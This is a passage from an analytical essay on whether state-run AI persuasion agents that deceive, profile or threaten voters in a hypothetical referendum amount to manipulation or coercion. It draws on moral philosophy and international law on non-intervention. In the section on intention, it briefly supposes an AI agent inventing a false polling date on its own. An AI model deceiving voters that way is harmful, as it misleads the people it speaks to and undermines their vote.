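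The conscription lie in variant 3 is manipulation for Noggle, and for Susser and colleagues, who treat deception as one of the manipulator's tools. *Defining Manipulation* distinguishes deception from manipulation, because a deceived voter does reflect, perhaps well, but on a false premise. The lie is wrong under either label. Noggle cites Charles Fried's argument that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that they believe it. State A broke that promise to every voter it told about conscription.

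Scholars disagree more about variant 4. The agents admit whom they work for, so both men know that State A wants a No, but they don't know that it has profiled them. Susser and colleagues would therefore call the practice manipulative, and they think precise targeting makes manipulation worse. Noggle would ask whether the officials believe the missiles are as frightening as the messages suggest. If they do, they are offering the anxious man a kind of counsel, though perhaps a cruel one.

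The lonely man has a stronger complaint. His fondness for the agent has no bearing on the alliance, and the officials know it. Noggle also argues that friendship contains an unspoken agreement not to manipulate each other, which strangers haven't made. State A encourages the man to rely on such an agreement by giving him three weeks of friendly attention, and then breaks it.

The false date in variant 5 fits Raz's contrast badly. It doesn't change the supporter's preference for joining the alliance or how she formed it, and she acts sensibly on what the agent told her. But she loses the option of voting, the sort of loss Raz associates with coercion. Noggle would still call the false date manipulation, because State A deliberately gave her a false belief.

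### Should manipulation count as coercion?

Immanuel Kant discusses a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he won't. The lender thinks she is agreeing to a loan. She can't agree to what is really happening, because the deception works only if she doesn't know about it. A robber's victim knows what is happening but has no real chance to refuse. Many Kantians conclude that force and deceit are both wrong because the victim can't consent to either. The voter in variant 2 agreed to chat with a retired teacher, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to chat with State A.

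Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, extends this to manipulation in general. His Kantian objection is that manipulation, like lies and paternalistic coercion, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Someone who cares only about welfare can also object to all three, because they replace the affected person's choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about that person's life. For instance, State A's officials won't have to live in State B after the vote.

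The argument from consent is weaker when the manipulation is open. The daughter knows what her father is doing and could go on holiday anyway. Few philosophers agree with Kant that every lie is wrong. Most would let an interrogator trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and bluffing in poker wrongs nobody, because the players have agreed to a game that includes it. Voters are a little like poker players because they expect campaigns to be one-sided, but they don't expect a foreign government to be posing as the retired teacher.

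Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, so a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, alongside force and threats, so an unchecked power to manipulate people is already domination. Suppose two million voters get used to confiding in State A's agents, and no court, regulator or rival can see what the agents write. State A would then have power over these voters even in a year when its agents didn't try to manipulate them. That power would be weaker than a slave owner's, because a voter can block the agent whenever she likes. The argument would also apply to a domestic company that ran the same agents.

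Kant and Pettit give good reasons to treat manipulation as a serious wrong, but there are also reasons not to call it coercion. One is that the victims need different kinds of help. Telling the bus driver's sister that State A is threatening her would be useless, since she already knows. She needs someone to protect her brother's job. A deceived voter needs information, and the experiment by Smith and colleagues suggests that a timely warning can help a great deal. Manipulation can also be worse than coercion in how long the harm lasts, since a false belief about conscription can outlast the campaign by years, while a frightened voter is free again once the threat is gone.

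Manipulation is also harder to prove. On Noggle's account, a judge deciding whether State A had manipulated the anxious man would have to establish how afraid the officials thought he should be, how afraid they thought he was, and how they expected their messages to affect him. Noggle suspects that this is partly why the law punishes fraud and perjury but not most other manipulation. He adds that people can usually judge such intentions only in those they know well, and that punishing those people is seldom the best response.

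The greatest danger of treating manipulation as coercion is censorship. An official can recognise a threat mainly by asking what will happen to the voter if she refuses, but to recognise manipulation he often has to decide which fears are excessive and which reasons are bad. Voters in a referendum disagree about exactly these questions, and a government that supports the alliance will tend to find warnings about missiles exaggerated. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a related complaint by Sarah Skwire, who suspects that two economists called various sales techniques manipulative because they thought the customers' choices too irrational to have any other explanation. If a government could treat manipulation as coercion, and used a definition as broad as Klenk's, it could suppress almost any effective campaign. False polling dates and false identities are safer targets, because an official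 can check both without deciding whether the alliance is a good idea.

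## What international law means by coercion between states

State B can make it a crime to spread false polling dates, but its police cannot reach State A's officials. To hold State A itself responsible, State B has to show that State A broke international law. The most promising rule is the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but lawyers have never agreed on what counts as coercion.

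### The rule and its two elements

The rule against states intervening in each other's affairs is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The UN Charter doesn't spell it out. Bayer (2025) points out in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* that Article 2(7), which people often cite for the rule, restricts only the United Nations.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), known as the Friendly Relations Declaration, is the fullest statement of the rule against intervention. It bars states from intervening in each other's internal or external affairs "for any reason whatever". It also bars them from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and from supporting armed or subversive activities aimed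 at violently overthrowing another state's government. A further sentence gives every state the right to choose its political system "without interference in any form", which, read alone, might forbid an ambassador to comment on an election.

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) said that unlawful intervention has two elements. It concerns a matter that the victim state may decide freely, and it uses coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

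The first element confines the rule to the reserved domain. International law sets the boundaries of this domain, so it shrinks as states take on new obligations. For example, no government is free to incite genocide. If a foreign state shut down the social media accounts a government was using to do this, it might break some other rule, but it wouldn't be intervening in the reserved domain. For the same reason, sanctions meant to make Russia stop its invasion of Ukraine aren't prohibited intervention, however coercive they are. The reserved domain is still large, and it clearly includes State B's choice of alliances and how it holds a referendum, so any dispute about State A's campaign will be about coercion.

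### What the Court decided

The Sandinista movement came to power in Nicaragua after President Somoza's government fell in 1979. The United States gave the new government aid at first, but stopped in 1981 and went on to support the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinistas. Nicaragua sued, and the United States refused to take part in the main stage of the case.

The International Court of Justice found that the United States had clearly breached the rule against intervention by giving the contras money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistic support. It was enough that the United States meant to coerce the Nicaraguan government on matters that government was free to decide, and did so by helping a group that wanted to overthrow it. The Court didn't need to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow it. Giving money alone was also intervention, although the Court didn't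 consider it a use of force. Food and medicine could count as intervention too, if the United States gave them only to the contras and their dependents instead of to everyone in need.

Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The Court said in one sentence that it was "unable to regard" such measures as a breach of the rule, and gave no reasons. The most likely explanation is that governments disagreed. Developing countries had long wanted to outlaw economic pressure, and Western countries, which often used it, had resisted.

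The Court did not define coercion. It said it would cover only the aspects of the rule that the dispute required. It called coercion "particularly obvious" where an intervention uses force, but left the less obvious cases open.

Some lawyers would settle what counts as coercion with a closed list of force, threats of force and support for armed groups. The list would be easy to apply, but the separate ban on force already covers most of it, and new techniques wouldn't count until states agreed to add them. There is much less disagreement about what coercion excludes. A government that only tries to convince another government, without threatening harm, isn't coercing it.

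### Extortion: demand, threat and harm

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that "coercion" covers two different ways of interfering with a state. He calls the more familiar one extortion. The coercing state demands something within the victim's reserved domain and threatens harm if the victim refuses. If the victim does refuse, the coercing state may inflict the harm to change the victim's mind. The harm doesn't have to involve the reserved domain. The neighbour who threatened to cut off the gas in January unless the government cancelled its vote was using extortion.

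This resembles Nozick's account of coercion between people, with one large difference. For Nozick, a threat that the victim defies is only an attempt to coerce. Milanovic thinks a threat against a state can be prohibited intervention even if the state defies it. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies imposed flight bans and trade restrictions on Qatar and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar was rich enough to hold out, and the coalition eventually gave up. If the rule required success, Qatar would have lost its legal complaint by resisting, while a poorer country that gave in would have kept its complaint.

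Bluffs also count as coercion. If State A did not intend to cut off the gas but State B reasonably believed it would, State A has still used a threat to change State B's decision.

How much harm a state has to threaten is harder to settle. One possible test is whether the threatened act would violate the victim's rights. State A would then be coercing State B if a treaty obliged State A to supply the gas. This test is close to Wertheimer's first test for individuals, and its advantage is that lawyers already know roughly which acts are illegal. But it would leave a state free to exploit a neighbour's dependence by threatening to end a favour it has no legal duty to provide.

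Milanovic would therefore also count threats of lawful harm as coercion if the harm is severe enough. He compares them to blackmail. It is usually legal to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and legal to ask the husband for money, but many countries make it a crime to demand money for keeping quiet. Severity depends on the victim, since a loss that would cripple San Marino might hardly affect the United States.

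The severity test is hard to reconcile with the Court's decision on the embargo against Nicaragua, which was surely severe for a small economy. It also leaves unclear where hard bargaining becomes coercion. For years Greece blocked Macedonia from joining NATO and the European Union because it objected to the country's name. A country is entitled to choose its own name, but Milanovic leaves open whether exclusion from the two organisations was harmful enough to count as coercion.

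### Control: taking the decision away

Now suppose that State A's hackers break into the database of State B's election commission and change the totals so that "No" wins. State A makes no demands or threats, and State B's government may never suspect tampering. The extortion model doesn't cover this kind of coercion, but governments that have published their views on the subject broadly agree that some election tampering of this kind is prohibited intervention.

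Milanovic explains it with a second model, coercion as control. Under this model, one state coerces another when it takes away that state's ability to control a matter within its reserved domain. The closest parallel among individuals is physical coercion. A police officer who locks someone in a cell doesn't need to change the prisoner's mind about staying there.

He finds the same pattern in older law. The Friendly Relations Declaration prohibits support for violent rebels whether or not the supporter demands anything. Many lawyers also think that recognising a breakaway region as a state too early is intervention, because it denies the government's authority over its own territory.

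The Nicaragua judgment is weaker evidence for the control model than the Declaration. Milanovic reads the finding on the contras as a case of control, since the Court didn't base it on any threat. But the Court did find that the United States meant to coerce the Nicaraguan government through the contras. Nicaragua had also pointed to statements by American officials that support for the contras would continue until its government changed course, which sounds much like extortion. Altering vote totals is a clearer example of control because it involves no demand.

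The control model could easily cover too much. The United States restricts exports of advanced microchips to China to slow China's own chip production. This reduces China's ability to carry out its chosen policy, but few people would say that refusing to sell a country a product amounts to taking control of its affairs. Milanovic considers this a difficult case and doesn't settle it.

### Why there is no single scale

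Milanovic argues that control doesn't lie on the same spectrum as influence. He rejects the idea of a single line running from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, on which one could judge a campaign solely by the strength of its influence.

In the referendum, the alliance is ahead by 400,000 votes, so State A can reverse the result by moving slightly more than 200,000 votes from Yes to No. If its hackers do this in the database, they influence no voters and put no pressure on ministers, but State B completely loses control of the decision. If honest agents persuade the same number of people to switch sides, the influence is enormous and the result is identical, but the ballots record what the voters decided.

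Making the agents more persuasive wouldn't bring them any closer to doing what the hackers did. Experimental evidence that AI conversations change a great many minds matters for other reasons, but it can't by itself establish that a state has lost control of its decision. An operation that hardly influences opinion may also still be coercive.

The distinction is harder to draw in a referendum than in a cabinet meeting, because the voters make the state's decision. Influencing them might take control from the state, much as bribing a judge takes control of a case from the court. The bribe works on one person's motives, but it also denies the parties a fair hearing. For this reason, some scholars, including Ido Kilovaty in the Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* (2024), want to add manipulation to the rule as an alternative to coercion. Milanovic's account would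 instead require showing that the influence had stopped the vote from working as State B's own decision.

### Intention, knowledge, failure and severity

Lawyers rarely have to argue about intention in cases of extortion, because a state that backs a demand with a threat obviously intends to change the victim's behaviour. They do have to argue about it in cases of control. Suppose State A plants malicious software in State B's military network, and the software accidentally spreads to the election commission and disrupts the vote. State A intended to break into a network, but not to interfere with the election.

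Several governments would require an intention to coerce, and Milanovic leans the same way, though he considers the law unsettled. Without such a requirement, a state whose factories polluted a river might count as coercing the country downstream into building a treatment plant. But a state that disrupts another's election does the same damage whatever it intended, and it has an incentive to call any disruption an accident.

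AI agents will make this excuse more plausible. If an agent made up a polling date by itself, the officials could say that they had meant to affect the referendum but not to stop anyone from voting. As with manipulation, they could no longer say this after reading the transcripts, because they would then know what the agent had told voters.

Extortion requires the victim state to know about the coercion, because a government can't give in to a demand it has never heard of. The control model has no such requirement. Altering vote totals works best if nobody notices, and it would be absurd for the most successful operations to be the lawful ones. A state can therefore be coerced without knowing it, whereas Susser and colleagues distinguish coercion of individuals from manipulation partly by saying that a coerced person knows what is happening to her.

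Milanovic would also count failed attempts at control as intervention. If State A pays officers in State B to stage a coup and the police arrest them the night before, State A has intervened, even though State B never lost control of anything. He would say the same of a hacking operation that State B's security services stopped in time. State A would owe less compensation for a failed attempt, because it had done less damage.

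He also thinks an operation should count as control only if it reaches some level of severity. Breaking into one voting machine is less serious than altering the count across a region. This condition is awkward to combine with the last one, because a failed attempt may have no effects. The sensible way to apply both is to ask how much control the operation could have taken away if it had worked.

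Severity is hardest to assess in cases of disinformation. Milanovic accepts that a disinformation campaign could in principle qualify as coercion, because the control model defines coercion by what a state loses, whatever the method. False stories could therefore be coercive, even though they are only words, if they seriously damage a state's ability to run its own political system.

But the effect is very hard to measure. State B can check for a suspected hack by comparing the paper ballots with the totals, but to measure the effect of a campaign of lies, it would have to know how people would have voted without them. In the example, a little over 200,000 voters switching sides moves the alliance's share by about two percentage points, and polls before a referendum are often wrong by more than that. Some of the people who heard a lie would have voted No anyway. State B might therefore be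 sure that State A had tried to deceive two million people without knowing whether it had changed the result.

If failed attempts count as coercion, State B wouldn't need to prove that the lies had worked. It would still need to show that they could have done serious harm, and there is less experience to judge that by than there is with coups.

### Whose act is it?

The rule against intervention binds only states. Bayer tests it with the case of a foreign billionaire who gives money to an extremist party and uses the social media platform he owns to spread disinformation in the party's favour and make its opponents harder to find. Bayer bases the case partly on Elon Musk, the owner of X, who endorsed members of the far-right AfD before Germany's 2025 election.

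Under Bayer's broad definition of coercion, interference like the billionaire's could qualify. But the billionaire hasn't broken the rule, because he isn't a state. The country he targets would have to attribute his conduct to a state, which means establishing that it legally counts as that state's act.

A person's conduct can be attributed to a state in four main ways. The person may belong to an organ of the state, such as a ministry, or may exercise governmental powers granted by law. The person may be acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Or the state may adopt the conduct as its own afterwards, though it will seldom adopt embarrassing conduct that it wants to hide.

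The dispute is usually over control. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control", which Bayer explains as specific direction of the operation. In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The Court rejected that test in 2007, and its own test remains the most widely accepted. Under the Court's test, the billionaire's campaign is his own act unless a government directed it.

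The same gap exists when a state may be involved but secrecy prevents anyone from proving it. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, new TikTok accounts posted AI-generated content in synchronised waves to promote a little-known candidate. The country's constitutional court annulled the election. Bayer notes that nobody has proved a link to a particular state, so Romania cannot lawfully take countermeasures against one.

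A state can't escape responsibility just by hiring a contractor. If State A tells a company which voters to contact and what to say, the company's campaign is State A's act. If State A pays the company and lets it choose its own targets, it is doubtful that the campaign is State A's act. State A is still responsible for the payment, just as the United States was responsible for its support to the contras. Paying rebels is coercive, but it is far from clear that paying a company to spread propaganda is.

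An AI company that acts alone is in the billionaire's position, though it may not be trying to influence anyone's politics. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) discusses such a case. Before Kenya's 2022 elections, researchers at Mozilla found more than 130 TikTok videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory content, with over four million views in total. TikTok's recommendation system had helped spread the videos, and the researchers found no foreign government behind their spread.

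Toma proposes a new legal category, with duties of disclosure and oversight, for systems that shape another country's politics, regardless of intent. This could be useful as regulation but less useful as an account of coercion, because a category based on effects alone could include any popular foreign search engine.

Bayer considers whether the duties of the billionaire's home state could fill the gap. The Court held in 1949 that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It is still unclear whether this covers political interference. In 2016 Ecuador cut off Julian Assange's internet access at its London embassy after WikiLeaks published emails during the American presidential campaign. Milanovic suggested that Ecuador might have thought the law required this. Others suspected political motives, and Bayer concludes that one ambiguous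 example can't create a duty for all states.

### What State B may do

If State A has broken the rule, State B may demand that it stop and repair the damage. State B may also take countermeasures, such as suspending an air transport treaty until the agents stop. These measures must be proportionate and directed only against the state responsible. If State B has blamed the wrong government, its countermeasure is unlawful. State B may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, even if State A has not broken the rule.

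Intervention that falls short of an armed attack doesn't entitle State B's allies to use force on its behalf. The United States had accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. The International Court of Justice held that, even if this were proved, only the victim states could have taken proportionate countermeasures, and the United States could not have intervened with force. Lawyers still disagree about whether other states may join in with peaceful countermeasures.

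### The six variants

In all six variants, the agents work for State A's government and the referendum falls within State B's reserved domain, so the only open question is whether the agents' conduct is coercive.

The honest agents in variant 1 don't coerce State B, even if they reverse the result, because they make no threat and leave the decision with the voters. But suppose an agent truthfully says that State A will stop gas deliveries if the alliance wins. This case fit Nozick's conditions poorly because no single voter could do much to prevent the penalty, but the electorate as a whole can prevent it by voting No. State A is presenting a demand and a threat to the people who make State B's decision, which is extortion if the loss of gas would be severe enough.

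Variant 2 is probably not prohibited intervention. The false identities involve no threat, and the voters still decide based on true facts, although they are wrong about who is supplying them. Milanovic says it is unclear whether secrecy should matter when one state funds a party or newspaper in another. If it should, the example of the retired teacher would be a stronger case of prohibited intervention.

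Disinformation like the conscription lie in variant 3 could in principle amount to control. State A intends to change the outcome by misleading voters about what they are choosing. State B would find it difficult to show that the lie was capable of a serious effect.

The late-night messages in variant 4 are harder to bring under the rule because they contain nothing false. State B's argument that it lost control of its referendum would be strongest if the messages worked regardless of what they said, so that the ballots no longer reflected the voters' judgment. That argument will be hard to make if the anxious man is only more worried about missiles than he should be.

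The two models are most useful for variant 5, in which a false polling date defrauds voters without coercing them but may well coerce the state. Alliance supporters who turn up on Monday have already decided how to vote, but their votes will never be counted, so the operation is much closer to deleting ballots than to changing minds. Reversing the result would take more than 400,000 such voters, but a smaller number could still be serious. The evidence would also be better than for the conscription lie, since officials could ask people outside a locked polling station why they had come.

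In variant 6, State A coerces individual voters but makes no demand of State B's government. Threats against individuals fall outside the rule unless a state uses them to coerce another state indirectly. State A is doing that, because it wants to keep one side's votes out of the count. Similarly, under the law of treaties, if someone obtains a country's signature by threatening its negotiator, the signature has no legal effect, even if nobody threatened the country itself.

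If the agents threaten 100,000 supporters and 20,000 stay at home, the alliance's lead falls to 380,000 and it wins comfortably. Those 20,000 people have still been coerced. Whether State B has also been coerced depends on how serious an attempt must be to count as coercion, and governments have not agreed on that.

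## Where states and scholars place disinformation campaigns

Governments broadly agree that one state may not hack another's vote count. In their published statements on how the rule against intervention applies online, they say much less about campaigns that only try to change voters' minds.

### What governments say

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, collects these statements and quotes more than 30 of them in *Prohibition of intervention*. The table compares the positions of eight countries and the African Union. Finland's row draws on a 2020 summary by the country's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland published its positions on public international law in cyberspace*.

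| Government | What makes an act coercive | Campaigns aimed at voters' minds |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2021) | It significantly influences or thwarts a state's internal processes and manifestly bends its will. The foreign state must intend to intervene. | Disinformation may count if it deliberately incites unrest that seriously impedes an election. So may operations that seriously disturb the political system, for example by eroding public trust or dissuading large groups from voting. |
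| United Kingdom (2022) | It deprives a state of control over a matter that the state may decide freely. | The election examples are altered counts and blocked voter registration. States may openly express views on other countries' democratic processes. |
| Netherlands (2019) | It compels a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. | The rule sets limits on attempts to influence elections through social media, but the text doesn't say when such an attempt is coercive. |
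| New Zealand (2020) | The foreign state intends to deprive the other of control, perhaps by subtle means. | The disinformation example concerns public health in a pandemic. The election examples are altering the tally and depriving many people of the ability to vote. |
| Canada (2022) | Its effects deprive a state of a free choice, or compel or impose an outcome. | Public diplomacy, criticism, persuasion and propaganda are not coercion. |
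| Finland (2020) | Its purpose is to compel or coerce a state. | The summary mentions neither elections nor disinformation. |
| Poland (2022) | It aims to influence a state's reserved decisions. There is no universally accepted definition. | A large, targeted disinformation campaign may count, particularly if it causes civil unrest that the state has to deal with. |
| Costa Rica (2023) | It deprives a state of the capacity for "free and informed choices". | Disinformation that seeks to mislead voters about the vote itself, candidates, polls or results may count. |
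| African Union (2024) | It belongs to a policy designed to restrain another state's will. It need not succeed. | The rule covers "instruments of information", but whether influence is coercive depends on the case. The text gives no election example. |

New Zealand's disinformation example is not about elections. Germany's first example is, but the lies in it start riots that keep people from voting. Neither example settles whether a lie is coercive if everyone can still vote and its only effect is that some people vote differently.

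Costa Rica comes closest to treating these lies as coercive. Its list clearly covers a false polling date. A lie that conscription would follow the referendum is harder to place, because it concerns what happens after the vote, but Costa Rica also mentions "false news" that interferes in another state's affairs.

Austria gives the example of a foreign state that spreads lies about a government's corruption until the government resigns. Austria calls this a violation. Yet its own definition requires an attempt to compel the other state to change its behaviour, and the foreign state in the example is only trying to create distrust.

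Governments that mention persuasion usually exempt it. Denmark, Norway and the Czech Republic do so in much the same terms as Canada. Norway would still forbid a foreign state from swaying an election by leaking hacked documents, which may be genuine. Iran's armed forces take a much broader view of forbidden intervention than any of these governments. Their examples include "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" and sending voters mass messages to affect the result. Their view would cover even the honest agents in variant 1.

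### How far the agreement reaches

In November 2024 the European Union and its member states adopted the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). It states that coercion "could mean" compelling another state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. It applies this only to interference with computer systems, cloud services and networks, and doesn't mention elections, disinformation or persuasion. The declaration leaves national positions in place, so Germany and Poland keep their broader ones.

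Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu surveyed the positions of NATO's 32 members on the law of cyber operations as of early 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, they found that 17 members had published their own positions and ten were on record only through the EU declaration. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. The survey found agreement that election interference can be prohibited intervention if a state is responsible for it. Members repeatedly give the example of tampering with electoral processes by cyber means.

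This agreement is narrower than "27 of 32 allies" suggests. Ten of the 27 are counted on the basis of a declaration that never mentions elections, and Kasper and Veersalu warn that silence on an issue doesn't signal agreement. The agreement covers the voting process but not persuasion, which several allies expressly exempt. A few allies have said that some campaigns of lies aimed at voters might qualify, and many have said nothing about them.

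Lawyers often supplement the official texts with the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Nineteen experts wrote the second edition, published in 2017, and the CCDCOE, which led the project, notes that it represents only their views. The manual defines coercion as an act "designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice" and requires an intention to coerce. Lawyers can still disagree about whether a misled electorate has lost its freedom of choice, so the definition doesn't decide the referendum cases.

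A third edition of the Tallinn Manual could be more specific, since governments have published most of their positions after 2017. The CCDCOE had begun work on it by 2021 and asked experts around the world to suggest changes. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced new material on settling disputes peacefully. In November 2026 the CCDCOE's home page did not announce a third edition, so the 2017 edition still appears to be current.

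### Three cases that a test should handle

Four legal scholars have proposed ways to decide the cases that governments leave open. The usual objection to such proposals is that they would outlaw ordinary foreign politics. Three cases help to check this:

- State A's public broadcaster runs a news channel in State B's language, under its own name, and its coverage favours a No.
- State A's president openly endorses a candidate in State B's next election.
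- State A pays for training and printing presses for a movement that wants free elections in a dictatorship.

### Wheatley: trying to change the vote

Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, defines coercion in three steps. A foreign power wants to make certain that a state does something. It uses a threat, force or "coercive manipulation" of the state's decision-making. The state then does what the foreign power wanted. Wheatley concludes that fake news operations are coercive if their purpose is to change how the electorate votes. He would also include disinformation meant to paralyse policy or, according to the accepted manuscript, to bring a population's views into line with the outside power's interests.

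Purpose can't be the whole test, because the president who endorses a candidate also wants people to vote differently. Her method is acceptable because she neither threatens nor manipulates anyone. The same is true of the broadcaster, as long as its news isn't fake, and of the support for the democracy movement, even though that support aims to change how a country is governed.

The definition also provides an answer to the objection that it is too broad. Someone who argues a case accepts that the audience may say no, whereas a coercer wants to be certain of the result. But this description of a coercer doesn't fit most liars well. State A might lie to two million people about conscription and merely hope that enough of them believe it.

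The last step causes a further problem. If it requires that the state do what the foreign power wanted, State B must again prove that the lie changed the result. If it requires only a lie designed to change votes, it isn't really a condition.

### Schmitt and Corn: hiding who is speaking

Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the 2017 Tallinn Manual, emphasizes concealment. He suggested that the covert nature of Russia's troll operation in 2016 had arguably "deprived the American electorate of its freedom of choice". On this view, the broadcaster and the president act lawfully because everyone knows who is speaking. Open support for the democracy movement is also lawful. The lawfulness of secret support is more doubtful, although secrecy may keep the movement's members out of prison.

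Schmitt's suggestion applies only to covert operations through which a foreign state intends to make another state decide something it otherwise wouldn't. His Just Security article, *Finland Sets Out Key Positions on International Cyber Law*, lists the difference between influential and coercive acts among the law's open questions.

It is hard to explain why concealment is coercive, since the voter who chats with the supposed retired teacher can still vote either way. Schmitt doesn't explain how his view fits definitions of coercion that require a threat.

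In *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, Corn tries to explain why deception can count as coercion. He argues that the rule protects a state's free will, and that nothing in the Nicaragua judgment makes a threat necessary. He compares this with criminal law, which often accepts deception as a substitute for force. Burglary traditionally required breaking into a house, but courts held that a burglar who tricked his way in had also broken in. English courts have recognised larceny by trick since at least 1779, reasoning that an owner who hands over property because of fraud hasn't really consented. American human trafficking law likewise treats fraud as an alternative to force. By analogy, Corn argues, a state that secretly deceives an electorate has "constructively" coerced it, meaning that the law should treat the deception as coercion.

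Corn recognises that a broad rule could prohibit legitimate statecraft and threaten free expression, so he proposes several limits. Open influence would stay lawful, however aggressive, because the targeted state can put the message in context and answer it. Deception would be prohibited only if the state intends to affect a reserved matter and the operation has a large enough potential impact, though he requires less impact for more important matters. He would strongly presume that covert deception aimed at voters is prohibited. He looks at potential rather than actual harm so that a state can respond before the vote. He requires no minimum number of victims, because a false report that a candidate has withdrawn could decide a close race by fooling a handful of people. He thinks the greater danger at present is a rule that prohibits too little.

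The broadcaster and the president pass this test easily. Support for the democracy movement also passes if it is open, but secret support could fail. So could the American officials in Cibralic's example, who give Latin American news outlets true reports but hide their source. Outside an election, their defenders could argue that the potential impact is too small, but just before one the presumption would count against them. Corn offers his test as a tool for the United States against Russia and China, but it would also restrict what American agencies can do in secret.

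One weakness of the analogy with fraud is that a burglar who tricks a householder wrongs the person he deceives, whereas in the referendum State A deceives voters but the legal claim belongs to State B. Corn's best example of a state as the victim is the American crime of conspiring to defraud the United States, with which prosecutors charged thirteen Russians in 2018. But that charge concerned the functions of agencies that enforce disclosure rules for foreign involvement in American politics. The example is a good reason to treat false identities as a fraud on regulators, but weaker support for the idea that deceiving voters coerces their state.

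### Tsagourias: protecting how a people decides

Tsagourias (2019), in *Electoral Cyber Interference, Self-Determination and The Principle of Non-Intervention in Cyberspace*, argues that a government's will is free only if the people formed it freely. The traditional reading of the rule against intervention protects a government's choices but ignores how that government got its authority. Tsagourias relies instead on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political status without outside interference. After a people gets its own state, this right continues as a right to govern itself, so the rule should primarily protect the people and the process by which they make up their minds.

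For Tsagourias, coercion means taking control of the process by which people form and express their political will. A foreign state can do this without visible conflict by changing people's preferences until they willingly choose what it wants. He gives the example of faked videos or recordings that discredit politicians during a campaign. He also thinks that disinformation combined with false identities distorts the process and prevents people from expressing their genuine will.

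To keep ordinary propaganda lawful, Tsagourias requires both intention and severity. The foreign state must intend to control the people's choice through false or misleading information. Investigators could infer this intention from the campaign's target, timing and scale, and from whether its material is authentic. Severity depends on the importance of the values at stake, how far the operation affects them and how many people it reaches. Tsagourias admits that no tool can measure the effect on votes, though he says researchers can estimate how many people saw the material. This leaves a serious gap, because people can see a message without being controlled by it.

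An open endorsement passes the test, and the broadcaster probably does too. But Tsagourias treats "partial truths" as a possible sign of wrongful intent, and nearly every campaign selects the facts that suit it, so the test has to depend mainly on the intention to control.

The democracy movement is the hardest case for Tsagourias. A dictatorship has no free process for outsiders to corrupt, so helping its opponents might serve self-determination. Tsagourias doesn't draw that conclusion. He says international law hasn't settled whether a cyber campaign to overthrow a dictatorship could be lawful or at least justified, and he would leave that question until lawyers know what intervention means. But on his account the two questions are hard to separate, because what counts as intervention depends on whether people were choosing freely beforehand.

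### The claim that a campaign violates sovereignty

State B could also try to avoid the dispute about coercion by arguing that State A violated its sovereignty. The Council of the European Union treats such a violation as unlawful even when it doesn't amount to intervention. A violation can occur when a state's cyber operation infringes another's territorial integrity, or interferes with or takes over "inherently governmental functions". The 2017 *Tallinn Manual* takes a similar view. The CCDCOE's *National position of Finland (2020)* quotes Finland as calling sovereignty "a primary rule of international law". Poland and Switzerland say that sovereignty is easier to violate than the rule against intervention.

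The argument is most useful when agents disrupt the vote itself. Schmitt explains in Just Security that interference with a governmental function need not cause physical damage, and gives disrupting an election as an example. State B's officials are responsible for telling people when to vote, and false dates interfere with that job. But forming an opinion about the alliance is up to the voters, so to bring the conscription lie under this rule, State B would have to argue that what its citizens believe is a function of government. Authoritarian governments would readily make the same claim.

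The United Kingdom rejects a separate sovereignty rule. In its 2022 statement, quoted by the CCDCOE, it accepts sovereignty as a general concept but considers it too general to yield a rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. It argues that any prohibition on state conduct must be clearly established in international law. It also wants to protect the legitimate online activity that constantly crosses borders. This concern is reasonable because, as the United States observed in 2016, the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other states' jurisdictions, so a strict rule would make violations routine.

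The British position means that the rule against intervention has to cover more conduct. This may be why the 2022 statement defines coercion so broadly that a state counts as coerced even if nobody can name a particular act it was forced to take.

Schmitt objects that without a sovereignty rule, many hostile operations that aren't coercive would be lawful, and their victims could not respond with countermeasures. When he wrote in 2020, no other state had clearly adopted the British view. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026 the United States had given it some support, but most NATO members still treated sovereignty as a binding rule.

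### What each approach would forbid

The table applies these approaches to the referendum. It assumes that each campaign is large enough to matter and that, under Wheatley's approach, a serious attempt is enough.

| Variant | Wheatley | Schmitt | Corn | Tsagourias | Sovereignty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labelled and truthful | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| 2. Truthful under false identities | Unclear | Arguably | Yes, presumably | Probably | Doubtful |
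| 3. False claims, honest label | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Doubtful |
| 4. Psychological weak points | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | Doubtful |
| 5. False voting date | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Threats against voters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

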